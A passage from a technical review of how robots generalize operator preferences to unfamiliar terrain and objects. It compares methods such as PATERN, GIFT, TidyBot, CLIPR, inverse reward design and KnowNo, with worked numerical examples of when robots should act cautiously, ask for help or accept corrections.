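PATERN can only give new terrain a rank that a known terrain already has. With three known terrains, it can't rank mulch below grass but above marble rocks. If no known cluster is close enough, it may be unable to assign a rank, though that is safer than forcing a match.

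A more serious problem is that many reasons for a preference have no effect on the robot's joints or feet. One is the wish to spare lawns, which shaped the rankings that Mao and colleagues used. Another is the wish to protect flower beds, which Karnan and colleagues mention as a common motive. Suppose the operator allows dirt paths, and the robot steps into a newly planted flower bed and damages it. The soil gives way about as much as the path does, so PATERN would match the bed to dirt and give it dirt's good rank. Even if the picture network had scored the bed badly, the disagreement would trigger the same procedure. After retraining, the robot would treat flower beds as good ground.

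None of the short tests included a pair like this. The trail comes closest, because the operator preferred dirt to mulch and both can be soft. PATERN could have reproduced that preference by inheritance alone only if it had matched dirt and mulch to different known terrains, but Karnan and colleagues don't report the matches.

### Objects that serve the same purpose

GIFT compares objects by what the operator seems to want them for. It starts with a reward function, a formula that gives higher scores to robot motions the operator prefers. A reward function learned from someone packing a paintbrush can depend on how close the paintbrush gets to the bag, but it gives no sensible score for clay. GIFT handles this by changing the function's inputs while keeping the function the same.

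A language model (GPT-4o) first compares the operator's demonstrations with other motions in the same scenes, such as those of a planner that takes the shortest path. It receives both as text, with numbers for how close the objects are to one another at each moment. It uses the differences to list three possible intents, such as "pack art supplies", in order of likelihood. In response to a second query, it writes a yes-or-no question that expresses the property the training objects share.

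A third query maps every new object to a training object that plays the same role or to the label "distractor". Under "pack art supplies", clay maps to the paintbrush, and a toothbrush maps to "distractor". The software swaps the names but keeps the positions, so a motion that puts clay in the bag gets the score for putting a paintbrush there. The new score for a motion *ξ* is *R*(*f*(*ξ*)), where *f* is the renaming and *R* is the old reward function. The researchers ran the mapping ten times and used the most common answer.

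GIFT was tested on four tasks with a simulated arm, using more than 50 objects that hadn't appeared in training. The arm had to carry a mug away from things that water would damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack, or put things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two versions with different intents. The backpack was for either art supplies or reading material, and the drawer was for either valuables or electronics.

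For each pair of motions, the researchers checked whether the score was higher for the one the operator would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and about 7% on the other two. The rival methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by asking the same language model without telling it the intent. The pattern of gains makes sense because a robot can use common sense to keep coffee away from electronics, but not to work out whether today's bag is for art or for reading.

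The rival methods' errors show why surface similarity fails. "Toothbrush" resembles the word "paintbrush", and a broomstick looks like a paintbrush, so the methods rated both as more similar to a paintbrush than clay was. Amin and colleagues even gave these methods the similarity cutoff that worked best on the test answers, but no cutoff can include clay while excluding a toothbrush that scores higher.

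The evidence is contradictory for the paper's other example, a paper ring that should stay out of a drawer for valuables. According to the text, both surface measures placed the paper ring close to a diamond ring and laptops far away, but according to the plot's caption, they did the opposite.

On a physical arm, GIFT scored a few ready-made motions, each with a different object, and gave high scores to packing clay and to storing a phone among the valuables. All the tests assumed that the robot already had correct names for the objects, so they exclude the recognition errors that affect other systems.

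### What GIFT's error bound covers

Renaming objects could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues derive a limit on the distortion. Call the arrangement of the robot and objects at one moment a state. Let *K*(*s*, *s*′) be the similarity of two states under the inferred intent, from 0 to 1. The derivation assumes that states with high similarity have nearly equal rewards:

|*R*(*s*) − *R*(*s*′)| ≤ *L* × (1 − *K*(*s*, *s*′))

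The constant *L* limits how much the reward can change as similarity falls. Adding up the differences over the states *s*ₜ of a motion gives

|*R*(*f*(*ξ*)) − *R*(*ξ*)| ≤ *L* × Σₜ (1 − *K*(*f*(*s*ₜ), *s*ₜ))

The algebra is correct, but the left side wrongly compares the new score with *R*(*ξ*), the score the old reward function would give the motion without any renaming. Amin and colleagues built GIFT because that score can be arbitrary when a motion involves clay, so staying close to it is not an advantage.

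In Amin and colleagues' implementation, the similarity is also either 0 or 1. When clay maps to the paintbrush, *K* is 1 and the limit is zero, so the assumption requires the old reward function to have scored clay exactly like a paintbrush. They acknowledge that the bound gives only some intuition for this binary version.

What matters to the operator is the distance from the true value of the motion, which we can call *V*(*ξ*). A standard inequality splits that error in two:

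|*R*(*f*(*ξ*)) − *V*(*ξ*)| ≤ |*R*(*f*(*ξ*)) − *V*(*f*(*ξ*))| + |*V*(*f*(*ξ*)) − *V*(*ξ*)|

The first part measures how well the old reward function fits the operator's values on the training objects, which more demonstrations can test. The second part measures how differently the operator values the new object and the one it was matched to. This difference is small only if the operator's values change smoothly with the similarity that the language model inferred.

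A wrong intent breaks that condition without changing the published error bound. Suppose the language model infers the intent "pack brushes". The toothbrush then matches the paintbrush with a similarity of 1, so the bound is still zero. But if the operator gives a packed paintbrush a value of 1 and a packed toothbrush a value of 0, the real error is 1. The robot would competently pack toothbrushes, which is a case of misgeneralization.

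GIFT also has no way to hold back when the intent is uncertain, whereas inverse reward design keeps track of several possible rewards. Amin and colleagues list this inability as a limitation of GIFT, along with the fact that language models vary unpredictably in how general an intent they write.

### Rules summarized from examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a tidying robot whose user types a few examples of where things go. A language model then condenses the examples into a rule. In one case, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model writes that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored ones in the closet. It then uses only this rule to decide where new objects go.

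On 96 written scenarios, this method put 91.2% of new objects where the user wanted them. The same model got 78.5% right when it saw the examples but didn't write a rule first, and 45.6% with no examples. Matching each new object to the example with the most similar CLIP text embedding got 83.7%. With rules written by a person, the model reached 97.5%, so most of the method's errors came from writing the wrong rule rather than misapplying it.

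Older language models did worse on new objects partly because they wrote rules that were too narrow. They often listed the example objects one by one, which gave no guidance about anything else.

A written rule also made recognition easier. The vision model classified 95.5% of objects correctly when it chose among the rule's few categories, such as clothing and fruit, compared with 52.3% when it chose among the names of all the objects in the tests. The physical robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. Its failures came from finding, recognizing and handling objects, and the language model chose the right place for every object that the overhead camera found.

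More recent tests are less favorable to summaries. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compared several methods using four language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The paper's own system, CLIPR, asks the user questions and writes a numbered list of rules from the answers. The table shows how often each method chose what the user preferred.

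| Task | No preference given | Examples, no rule | Rule from examples (TidyBot) | Rules from questions (CLIPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Tidying a house | 28.0% | 38.1% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Fetching items by strict priority | 30.8% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

With these newer models, condensing the examples into a rule no longer gave a clear advantage over showing the examples directly. A rule is still useful because the operator can read it. In the researchers' study with 30 people, almost all agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

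Summarizing examples failed on the last task, where the user ranked Coke above Pepsi and Pepsi above Sprite, and had similar orders for nine other categories. Probably no shared property would let a model infer such a ranking from a few cases, so the TidyBot method did no better than having no information. CLIPR could ask the user questions, so its advantage in the table reflects better information as well as better rules. The users in these tests were language models following invented profiles.

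The study with people included unfamiliar objects and situations, some of them outside the kitchen. CLIPR got 87.3% of these right, compared with 85.3% for a method that just kept the transcript of its questions and the answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The new situations all depended on the same seven preferences that the training scenarios covered, such as hot or cold drinks. They therefore test whether a system can apply a known preference to a new object, which is easier than deciding how broadly the preference was meant to apply.

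### How broadly an example should apply

The demonstrations with the paintbrush and the sketchbook fit both a broad rule, "pack art supplies", and a narrower one, "pack what you need to paint or draw on paper". Only the broad rule would include the clay. Because the demonstrations don't show which rule the operator meant, a better language model could only make a better guess about what people usually mean.

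More examples of the same kind give only limited help, because both rules still fit if the operator also packs watercolors. The examples do provide some indirect evidence for the narrow rule. Suppose there are ten art supplies on the table, six of them for work on paper, and the operator picks examples at random from the things they want packed. The first two examples are certain to be for work on paper under the narrow rule, but the probability is only 6/10 × 5/9, or one third, under the broad rule. These two examples therefore favor the narrow rule by three to one, and the watercolors raise that to six to one.

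This calculation depends on which other items were on the table. If there were no clay or other sculpting materials, the operator couldn't have packed them, and the examples would favor neither rule. Operators also tend to choose typical examples instead of random ones. A system that records only what the operator packed can't correct for either effect.

Settling which rule is right takes evidence about something the rules treat differently. If the clay was in plain view and the operator left it behind despite having room in the bag, the narrow rule is probably right. Packing a sculpting tool would show that the narrow rule is wrong. The operator could also settle the question by stating the purpose, for example "we're doing watercolors today".

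GIFT's comparison motions don't reliably supply this kind of evidence. A shortest-path motion can show that the operator went out of their way to pack the paintbrush, but not that they considered the clay and rejected it. GIFT also instructs the language model to name categories instead of particular objects, which pushes it toward broad rules. An operator who wanted only that one sketchbook would still get a rule covering a whole category.

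*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same laboratory at MIT, treats the wrong level of generality as an error an operator can correct. Its system, FLEX, keeps a list of what matters in a task. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the list, broadens that entry to electronics, and removes items that now seem irrelevant. In a simulated test that required only broadening, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior. The next best method, which asked a language model for the whole revised list at once, scored 0.72.

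In all three of FLEX's robot-arm tasks, the right answer was a familiar category: electronics, flammable things or fragile things. The 12 people in its user study also worked toward preferences that the researchers had chosen. A system can therefore do well on these tests by broadening a preference the way most people would. The paper acknowledges that FLEX fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. For example, if someone worries about an old laptop but owns a waterproof phone, the robot would avoid both.

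Other researchers also infer preferences from what the operator does. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines the operator's instruction with demonstrations in a task where a robot arm hands over a coffee mug. The instruction helps identify which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter, and the demonstrations help clarify the instruction when it is vague. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, 2024) uses changes in behavior. For example, if an operator who used to pack clay starts leaving it out, a language model proposes hidden preferences that could explain the change. It uses the most likely one to decide which features of the scene the robot should represent, or queries the operator when it is uncertain.

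Checking a rule against past decisions doesn't determine how broad it should be. CLIPR accepts a revised rule if it does at least as well as the old one on recorded decisions. The two art rules do equally well until clay appears, so either could replace the other. The check also doesn't always block bad information. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, 8 of the 33 revisions that CLIPR proposed still passed.

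## Acting cautiously, asking and accepting corrections

When an operator's preference doesn't determine how a robot should treat something, the robot can avoid it, ask about it, or guess and let the operator correct the result. GIFT always guesses, because it acts on a single inferred intent even when the evidence for that intent is weak.

### Treating stated costs as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer who expects a robot to encounter only dirt and grass, and who writes an objective that keeps it off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes the objective literally, whether it drives in depends on whatever value its software happens to compute for lava.

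Their method treats the written objective as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behavior in the place they had in mind. The paper works with rewards, but costs give the same result with the sign reversed. Let *v* be the costs the designer wrote and *c* a candidate for the true costs per meter. Then

*P*(*c* | *v*) ∝ *P*(*c*) × exp(−*β* *c*·*n*(*v*)) / *Z*(*c*)

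*P*(*c*) is the prior, the probability of *c* before seeing the written costs. The list *n*(*v*) gives the meters of each terrain on the route the robot would take at the training site if it followed *v*, so *c*·*n*(*v*) is the true cost of that route if *c* is right. *Z*(*c*) sums the same exponential over every *v* the designer could have written. A higher *β* means a more reliable designer.

Suppose the training site has a 10-meter dirt path and a 6-meter shortcut across grass. Dirt costs 1 per meter, and grass is equally likely to cost 1 or 3. The designer wrote costs that send the robot along the path. If grass really costs 3, the path costs 10 and the shortcut 18, and with *β* at 0.5 a designer would favor the path 98% of the time. If grass really costs 1, the shortcut costs 6, and a designer would favor the path 12% of the time. The written costs therefore raise the probability that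 grass costs 3 from 50% to 89%.

The training site has no lava, so *n*(*v*) contains a zero for lava whatever the designer writes. The cost of lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z*(*c*), and its probabilities stay the same as in the prior, as long as the prior treats lava as unrelated to the other terrains. If the site had contained lava, these probabilities could have changed, because a designer who watched the robot cross it and left the costs alone probably didn't mind.

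### Going around what is uncertain

This uncertainty has no effect if the planner uses average costs. Suppose the delivery robot's prior gives equal probability to mulch costs of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6 per meter. The robot can cross 10 meters of mulch or take 30 meters of pavement at 0.1 per meter. The average cost of mulch is 0.25 per meter, so the expected cost is 2.5 for the shortcut and 3 for the pavement, and the robot crosses the mulch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several candidates from the posterior and plan for the worst one. At 0.6 per meter, the shortcut has a cost of 6, so the robot takes the pavement. OVERSEEC applies a cruder form of this caution by giving unassigned pixels the maximum cost.

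Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors had always given matching readings during training, but one classified some new cells as grass while the other classified them as the goal. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors classified as the goal.

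Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to each other. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In the researchers' trials, comparing each route with typical behavior on the training map worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. The researchers expect the best reference point to vary between situations.

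This caution also makes the robot avoid harmless new things. If the new surface is a rubber mat with a true penalty of 0.05 per meter, the robot takes the pavement for a total penalty of 3, when crossing the mat would have incurred only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The longest detour the robot would accept depends on the worst penalty the prior allows. If that penalty is 0.6 per meter, the robot would accept up to 60 meters of pavement to avoid 10 meters of mat, and if it is 6 per meter, up to 600.

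Caution also fails if the software doesn't recognize that something is new. A delivery robot that classifies mulch as dirt will be confident about how strongly to avoid it. In a harder version of the lava test, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, with no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer defined the reward directly on those numbers. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or goal. The robot's candidate rewards were still weighted sums of the 50 numbers, so it was harder to match behavior planned from the classifier's labels and to work out what remained uncertain. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier could label lava as the goal.

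### Successors to inverse reward design

The original paper predicted that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning and lists several ways to be cautious, such as assuming the worst case for each position or for a whole route.

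*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that write many answers and return the one with the highest score from a reward model. With enough answers to choose from, the winner may be an odd one that the reward model overrates. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = score − *λ* × uncertainty

With *λ* at 0.5, an unusual answer with a score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.5 drops to 0.65. An ordinary answer with a score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1 drops only to 0.75, so it is chosen instead. This would happen even if the unusual answer were better.

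Other theoretical work lets the system ask a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that if the mentor called an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. The agent can then rely on earlier answers in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work to settings where mistakes can be permanent and the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. This approach depends on how similarity is measured. By PATERN's measure, a flower bed can resemble a dirt path closely enough that the robot would not ask.

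### Asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Given an instruction and a list of the objects in view, a language model proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

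These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them on examples for which people have marked the correct option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. With *N* examples and an allowed error rate *ε*, KnowNo sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, as the threshold. For 99 examples and an error rate of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90.

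If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. When a person tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it might give 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one. It keeps both, so it asks which one the person meant. If the plastic bowl had 0.85, the robot would keep only that option and act without asking.

The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. In 90 of those positions, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct option remains. The 90% rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 examples, the true rate is typically within about three points of 90%. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. For plans with several steps, they score each example by its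 worst step.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts and candy. The language model saw only some of these preferences, so it could not always determine where an item belonged. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

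A worse language model makes the robot ask more often. In a kitchen test, KnowNo asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with the older GPT-3.5, although both met the target for correct plans. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo also asks too often when the instruction is clear, and reduced these questions by improving the model's reasoning about ambiguity.

KnowNo assumes that the list of objects is right, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the second assumption. Its system samples ten possible motions, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of the outcomes with the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If one motion remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several options remain,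 it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control.

For example, someone might ask for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If every sampled motion uses the right-hand hole, a simple check tends to approve that choice. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the person might mean, including that they are left-handed. The model then considers that possibility even though no sampled motion fits it, so "none of the above" remains a possible answer.

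### When deployment doesn't resemble calibration

The 90% guarantee requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration examples, and an unseen category breaks that requirement. Suppose the correct option remains in 90% of familiar cases but only half of those that involve mulch. If mulch appears in one case in five, the overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. The robot may not ask more often when mulch is involved, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong option.

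Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, calculate a limit on classifiers that can only name categories they have already seen. If the next item belongs to a new category with probability *p*, a set of seen categories can't contain the right one more than 1 − *p* of the time. In their example *p* is 0.5, so a method meant to include the right category 90% of the time does so at most 50% of the time.

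To address this, Xie and colleagues add a placeholder that stands for any new category, and include it when the data can't rule out that the item is new. Their test for this is related to the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next item is new, which is the share of items whose category has appeared exactly once. If 8 of 200 photographs show a kind of ground that appears in no other photograph, the estimate is 4%. On photographs of faces, the method met its target of 80%, while the standard method fell short. But Xie and colleagues still assume that new categories turn up at the same rate in calibration and deployment, which doesn't hold for a robot calibrated on campus and then sent to a garden center.

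Other researchers try to repair the threshold after conditions change. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabeled data from the new setting to estimate how much of the guarantee is lost and recover some of it. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also use unlabeled data to reduce the loss, but their method leaves larger sets of remaining options, which means more questions from a robot. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adjusts the threshold during operation and asks for more feedback when the expert's behavior seems to have changed. None of these methods restores the original guarantee for a thing that nobody has yet labeled. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which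 calibrates failure alarms for a two-armed robot, states that its guarantees do not strictly hold for deployment data.

The guarantee can still hold in practice. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to leave fewer options open, calibrated it on tasks with keys, balls, boxes and doors, and tested it on tasks with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It produced correct plans in 98.1% of cases, above the 95% target, and asked for help at 6% of steps. A version with ordinary fine-tuning produced correct plans in 95.1% of cases and asked for help at 11.7% of steps.

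This is an easy kind of novelty, though, because the robot had the same six actions and four types of task, and a text description named every object. Fetching a hydrant takes the same steps as fetching a key. Mulch is harder because what the robot should do depends on what mulch is and how the operator feels about it.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on whole tasks instead of single choices. A small network estimates how far the robot's next motion is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks when the estimate is above a threshold. They try each candidate threshold on a set of practice tasks and keep it only if so few tasks fail that its true failure rate is very likely below a chosen limit. For example, with 100 practice tasks, ten candidate thresholds, a failure limit of 20% and a 5% chance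 of approving a bad threshold, they keep a threshold only if at most nine tasks fail.

The expert's answers go into a memory that the robot consults later. Because this changes the robot's behavior, Liu and colleagues recalibrate with new tasks after each round. In simulation, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less over the rounds. Handling mulch this way would mean recalibrating with tasks that include it, which takes more effort than answering one question. Simpler thresholds may not be enough for vision-language-action models. *INSIGHT* (2025), which also predicts when such a model needs help, found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline for comparison.

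### Corrections about something the robot does not represent

A robot that learns from corrections usually assumes that each one concerns something it already represents. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's cost function has no term for height above the table, the robot may infer that the person cares about something else.

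Bobu and colleagues' method estimates how well, if at all, the robot can explain a person's push. It models the probability of a correction as proportional to exp(−*β* × cost), where the cost comes from one candidate for what the person wants. Most methods fix *β* in advance, but this one estimates it for each candidate and calls it situational confidence.

Suppose the person can either push the arm down or leave it alone, and under every candidate the push has a cost of 3 and leaving the arm alone has a cost of 1. If *β* is 2, the probability of a push is 1.8%. If *β* is 0, the person's choice is unrelated to the modeled costs and the probability is 50%. The push is 28 times as likely with *β* at 0, so confidence falls for every candidate. The robot can then avoid drawing a strong conclusion from a correction that doesn't fit any of them.

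The method fails when the robot's existing features can explain a correction that was made for another reason. For example, an operator might steer the delivery robot away from a bed of mulch with a bench beside it. The robot has no feature for mulch but has one for distance to obstacles, so "stay farther from benches" also explains the correction. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to get worse as robots represent more features, because some combination of features will fit almost any single correction. Only more corrections, in varied places, would rule out the bench as the explanation. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, which updates only the feature that the correction changed most, but in this example that feature could well be the distance to the bench.

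Once a robot has detected a missing feature, it needs data about that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the person guides the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is absent, such as from above a laptop to the side of it. A network learns to output a number that falls along each path, and the robot adds this number to its cost function. In tests on a robot arm, this took less data and generalized better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses such paths to teach every feature from the start, one at a time. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* lets the person move objects as well as guide the robot, so an operator might not have to drive onto the mulch to show what to avoid.

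The robot can also name a feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, and then request demonstrations, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). This method suits features that the robot represents but has learned too little about, so a robot with no feature for mulch can't use it to ask about mulch.

### Corrections in words

A spoken correction can name the missing feature directly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, FLEX first checks whether its list of features already covers what the person said, and adds one only if it doesn't. This check avoids the problem with the bench, because the robot is unlikely to mistake "keep off the mulch" for a correction about benches, though it still has to find the mulch.

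People can also change a robot's hard limits during operation by describing them in words. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a person tells a robot about a coffee spill or an area behind caution tape. A vision-language model uses the sentence and the camera image to mark the forbidden area. A safety controller then calculates the positions and speeds from which the robot could no longer avoid that area. For example, a robot moving at 2 meters per second that can brake at 2 meters per second squared needs 1 meter to stop, so the controller has to intervene at least 1 meter from the edge.

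That calculation, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, is normally too slow to repeat from scratch while the robot moves, so the system updates its previous solution instead. The robot stayed within the new limits in simulation and on hardware. As with an impassable value on a cost map, the robot won't cross a hard limit to shorten its route, but a wrongly marked area can block it completely.

### Restricting a place

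A keep-out zone, like those an operator can draw in Nav2, forbids a place instead of a category. The robot has to know its position accurately, but it doesn't have to recognize anything.

California uses this approach for driverless cars in emergencies. The state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, defines an emergency geofencing message as one that directs a vehicle to leave or avoid an area. The message can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that local emergency officials may issue these directives electronically. The DMV updated its rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous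 vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies have two minutes to clear their vehicles from an active emergency zone.

The car doesn't need to have learned what a fire hose or a downed power line looks like. But someone has to know about the emergency and send the message, and the directive doesn't cover a power line that falls on another street. A rule about a category would cover every downed power line the car can recognize, including ones nobody has reported.

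### What each approach costs the operator

The table shows how often robots asked for help and how often they failed with and without it. The tasks differ, so comparing rows doesn't show which method is better.

| System and task | How often it asked | Failures without help | Failures with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, sorting food | 58% of steps | 62% | 26% |
| KnowNo, kitchen tasks | 67% of tasks | 49% | 24% |
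| Liu and colleagues, MiniVLA model | 21% of decisions | 48% | 37% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA model | 33% of decisions | 43% | 31% |
| Liu and colleagues, π₀-FAST model | 49% of decisions | 37% | 28% |

These rates are high for an operator who wants the robot to work alone. In the last three rows, another trained policy acted as the expert, so no person had to answer. When the π₀-FAST robot asked just as often but at random moments, its failures fell only from 37% to 35%, so it matters when the robot asks.

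Corrections seem to take less of a person's time when studies count only the time spent controlling the robot. In Yuan and colleagues' cup task, a person who watched and intervened at will was in control for 10% of the steps, but that figure leaves out the time spent watching, which took up every trial. Their own system needed help for 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step. A system that asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed needed help for 16%.

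In the mulch example, the cautious robot's path has a cost of 3 on every trip. If the robot asks and gets a correct answer, it crosses when mulch costs 0.05 or 0.1 per meter and takes the pavement when mulch costs 0.6. The trip then costs 0.5, 1 or 3, an average of 1.5. The answer therefore saves an average of 1.5 per trip, equivalent to 15 meters of pavement. That may not justify interrupting someone for a single delivery, but over a hundred deliveries it saves the equivalent of 1.5 kilometers, provided the system stores the answer and recognizes mulch the next time.

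A robot that crosses first and accepts corrections incurs an average penalty of 2.5 on the first trip and 1.5 afterward if the operator notices the mistake. Given these numbers, guessing is better than permanent caution even on the first trip. With lava, the first mistake would destroy the robot before anyone could correct it.

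## Policies that take a preference as input

A planner can follow any preference that someone writes into its cost map. Many robots, especially arms that handle objects, use a policy without such a map. The policy then has to take the preference as an input and learn in training what that input means. The simplest input is a short list of numbers.

### Preferences as weights

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much of a single reward as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards at once, one for each objective, such as speed or low energy use. The operator supplies a list of weights *w*, which are never negative and add up to 1, and the policy tries to maximize

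*w*·*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Training typically draws new random preference weights for each attempt, so that a single policy learns to act well under all of them (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026, *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*). The operator can then change the weights at deployment, even mid-task, without retraining.

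Suppose the delivery robot has two objectives, to travel a short distance and to stay off grass. The 30-meter pavement route has a reward of (−30, 0), and the 10-meter shortcut across grass has a reward of (−10, −10). If distance has weight *w* and grass has weight 1 − *w*, the pavement scores −30*w* and the shortcut scores −10*w* − 10(1 − *w*), which equals −10 for any *w*, so the robot takes the pavement when *w* is below one third.

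Some reasonable preferences don't correspond to any weights. A third route might be 22 meters long, with 6 meters on grass. It is shorter than the pavement and crosses less grass than the shortcut, so it would suit an operator who wants the shortest route with no more than 6 meters of grass. Its score, −6 − 16*w*, beats the shortcut's only if *w* is below 0.25 and the pavement's only if *w* is above about 0.43, so the robot never takes it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note this limit and add that weights can't enforce a strict order of priority among objectives.

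For unseen categories, the most important limit of the formula is that it can't distinguish between routes with the same rewards. Two 20-meter routes without any grass, one over pavement and one over mulch, both have rewards of (−20, 0), so they get the same score whatever the weights. Adding a third weight at deployment wouldn't help, because the policy has learned to use only two and no reward in its training depended on mulch. If mulch slowed the robot down and speed were an objective, the operator could discourage mulch indirectly by giving speed more weight, but this would also discourage everything else that slows the robot.

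### When the policy ignores its weights

A policy can also ignore weights for objectives that it did train on, and the usual scores may not reveal this. For example, expected utility takes the policy's best result for each set of weights, even if the policy produced that result under different weights, and averages the scores of these results. Suppose a policy ignores its weights and picks the pavement or the shortcut at random. With *w* at 0.1, the two routes score −3 and −10, so the policy averages −6.5. Its score under expected utility is still −3, the same as for a policy that always follows its weights, because the pavement is among its results.

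Another common score, hypervolume, measures how much of the space of possible rewards the policy's results cover, and it has the same limitation. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking each objective directly by ranking the weights, ranking the rewards that the policy earned under them, and measuring how well the two rankings agree. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which steers a humanoid robot with weights, reports hypervolume and expected utility.

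Training can also narrow the range of weights a policy can follow. Some methods reuse past attempts by replacing the requested weights with the trade-off the robot achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. Its attempts all achieve much the same trade-off, so the network trains on a small cluster of weights instead of the full range. A different risk is that some choices of weights could switch off the rewards for the basic task. *PCHC* (2026), another humanoid controller, prevents this by keeping those rewards separate from the weighted objectives.

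### One number for caution

*PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single number to represent an operator's attitude to risk. Its system recommends routes and speeds to a person driving an off-road vehicle by remote control. The operator first answers five questions about their confidence and how they trade speed against safety, and their total score classes them as aggressive, neutral or conservative.

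A network predicts five cost maps and five speed maps for the same ground. It learns the costs from recorded drives by lowering the cost of places where people drove and raising the cost of places where only the planner's routes went. The operator's preference affects only how the software combines the maps and is not an input to the network. For each cell, the conservative setting takes the highest of the five costs, the neutral setting averages the highest three, and the aggressive setting averages all five. If the costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the three settings give the cell a cost of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. For speed, they take the lowest, middle and highest of the five predictions.

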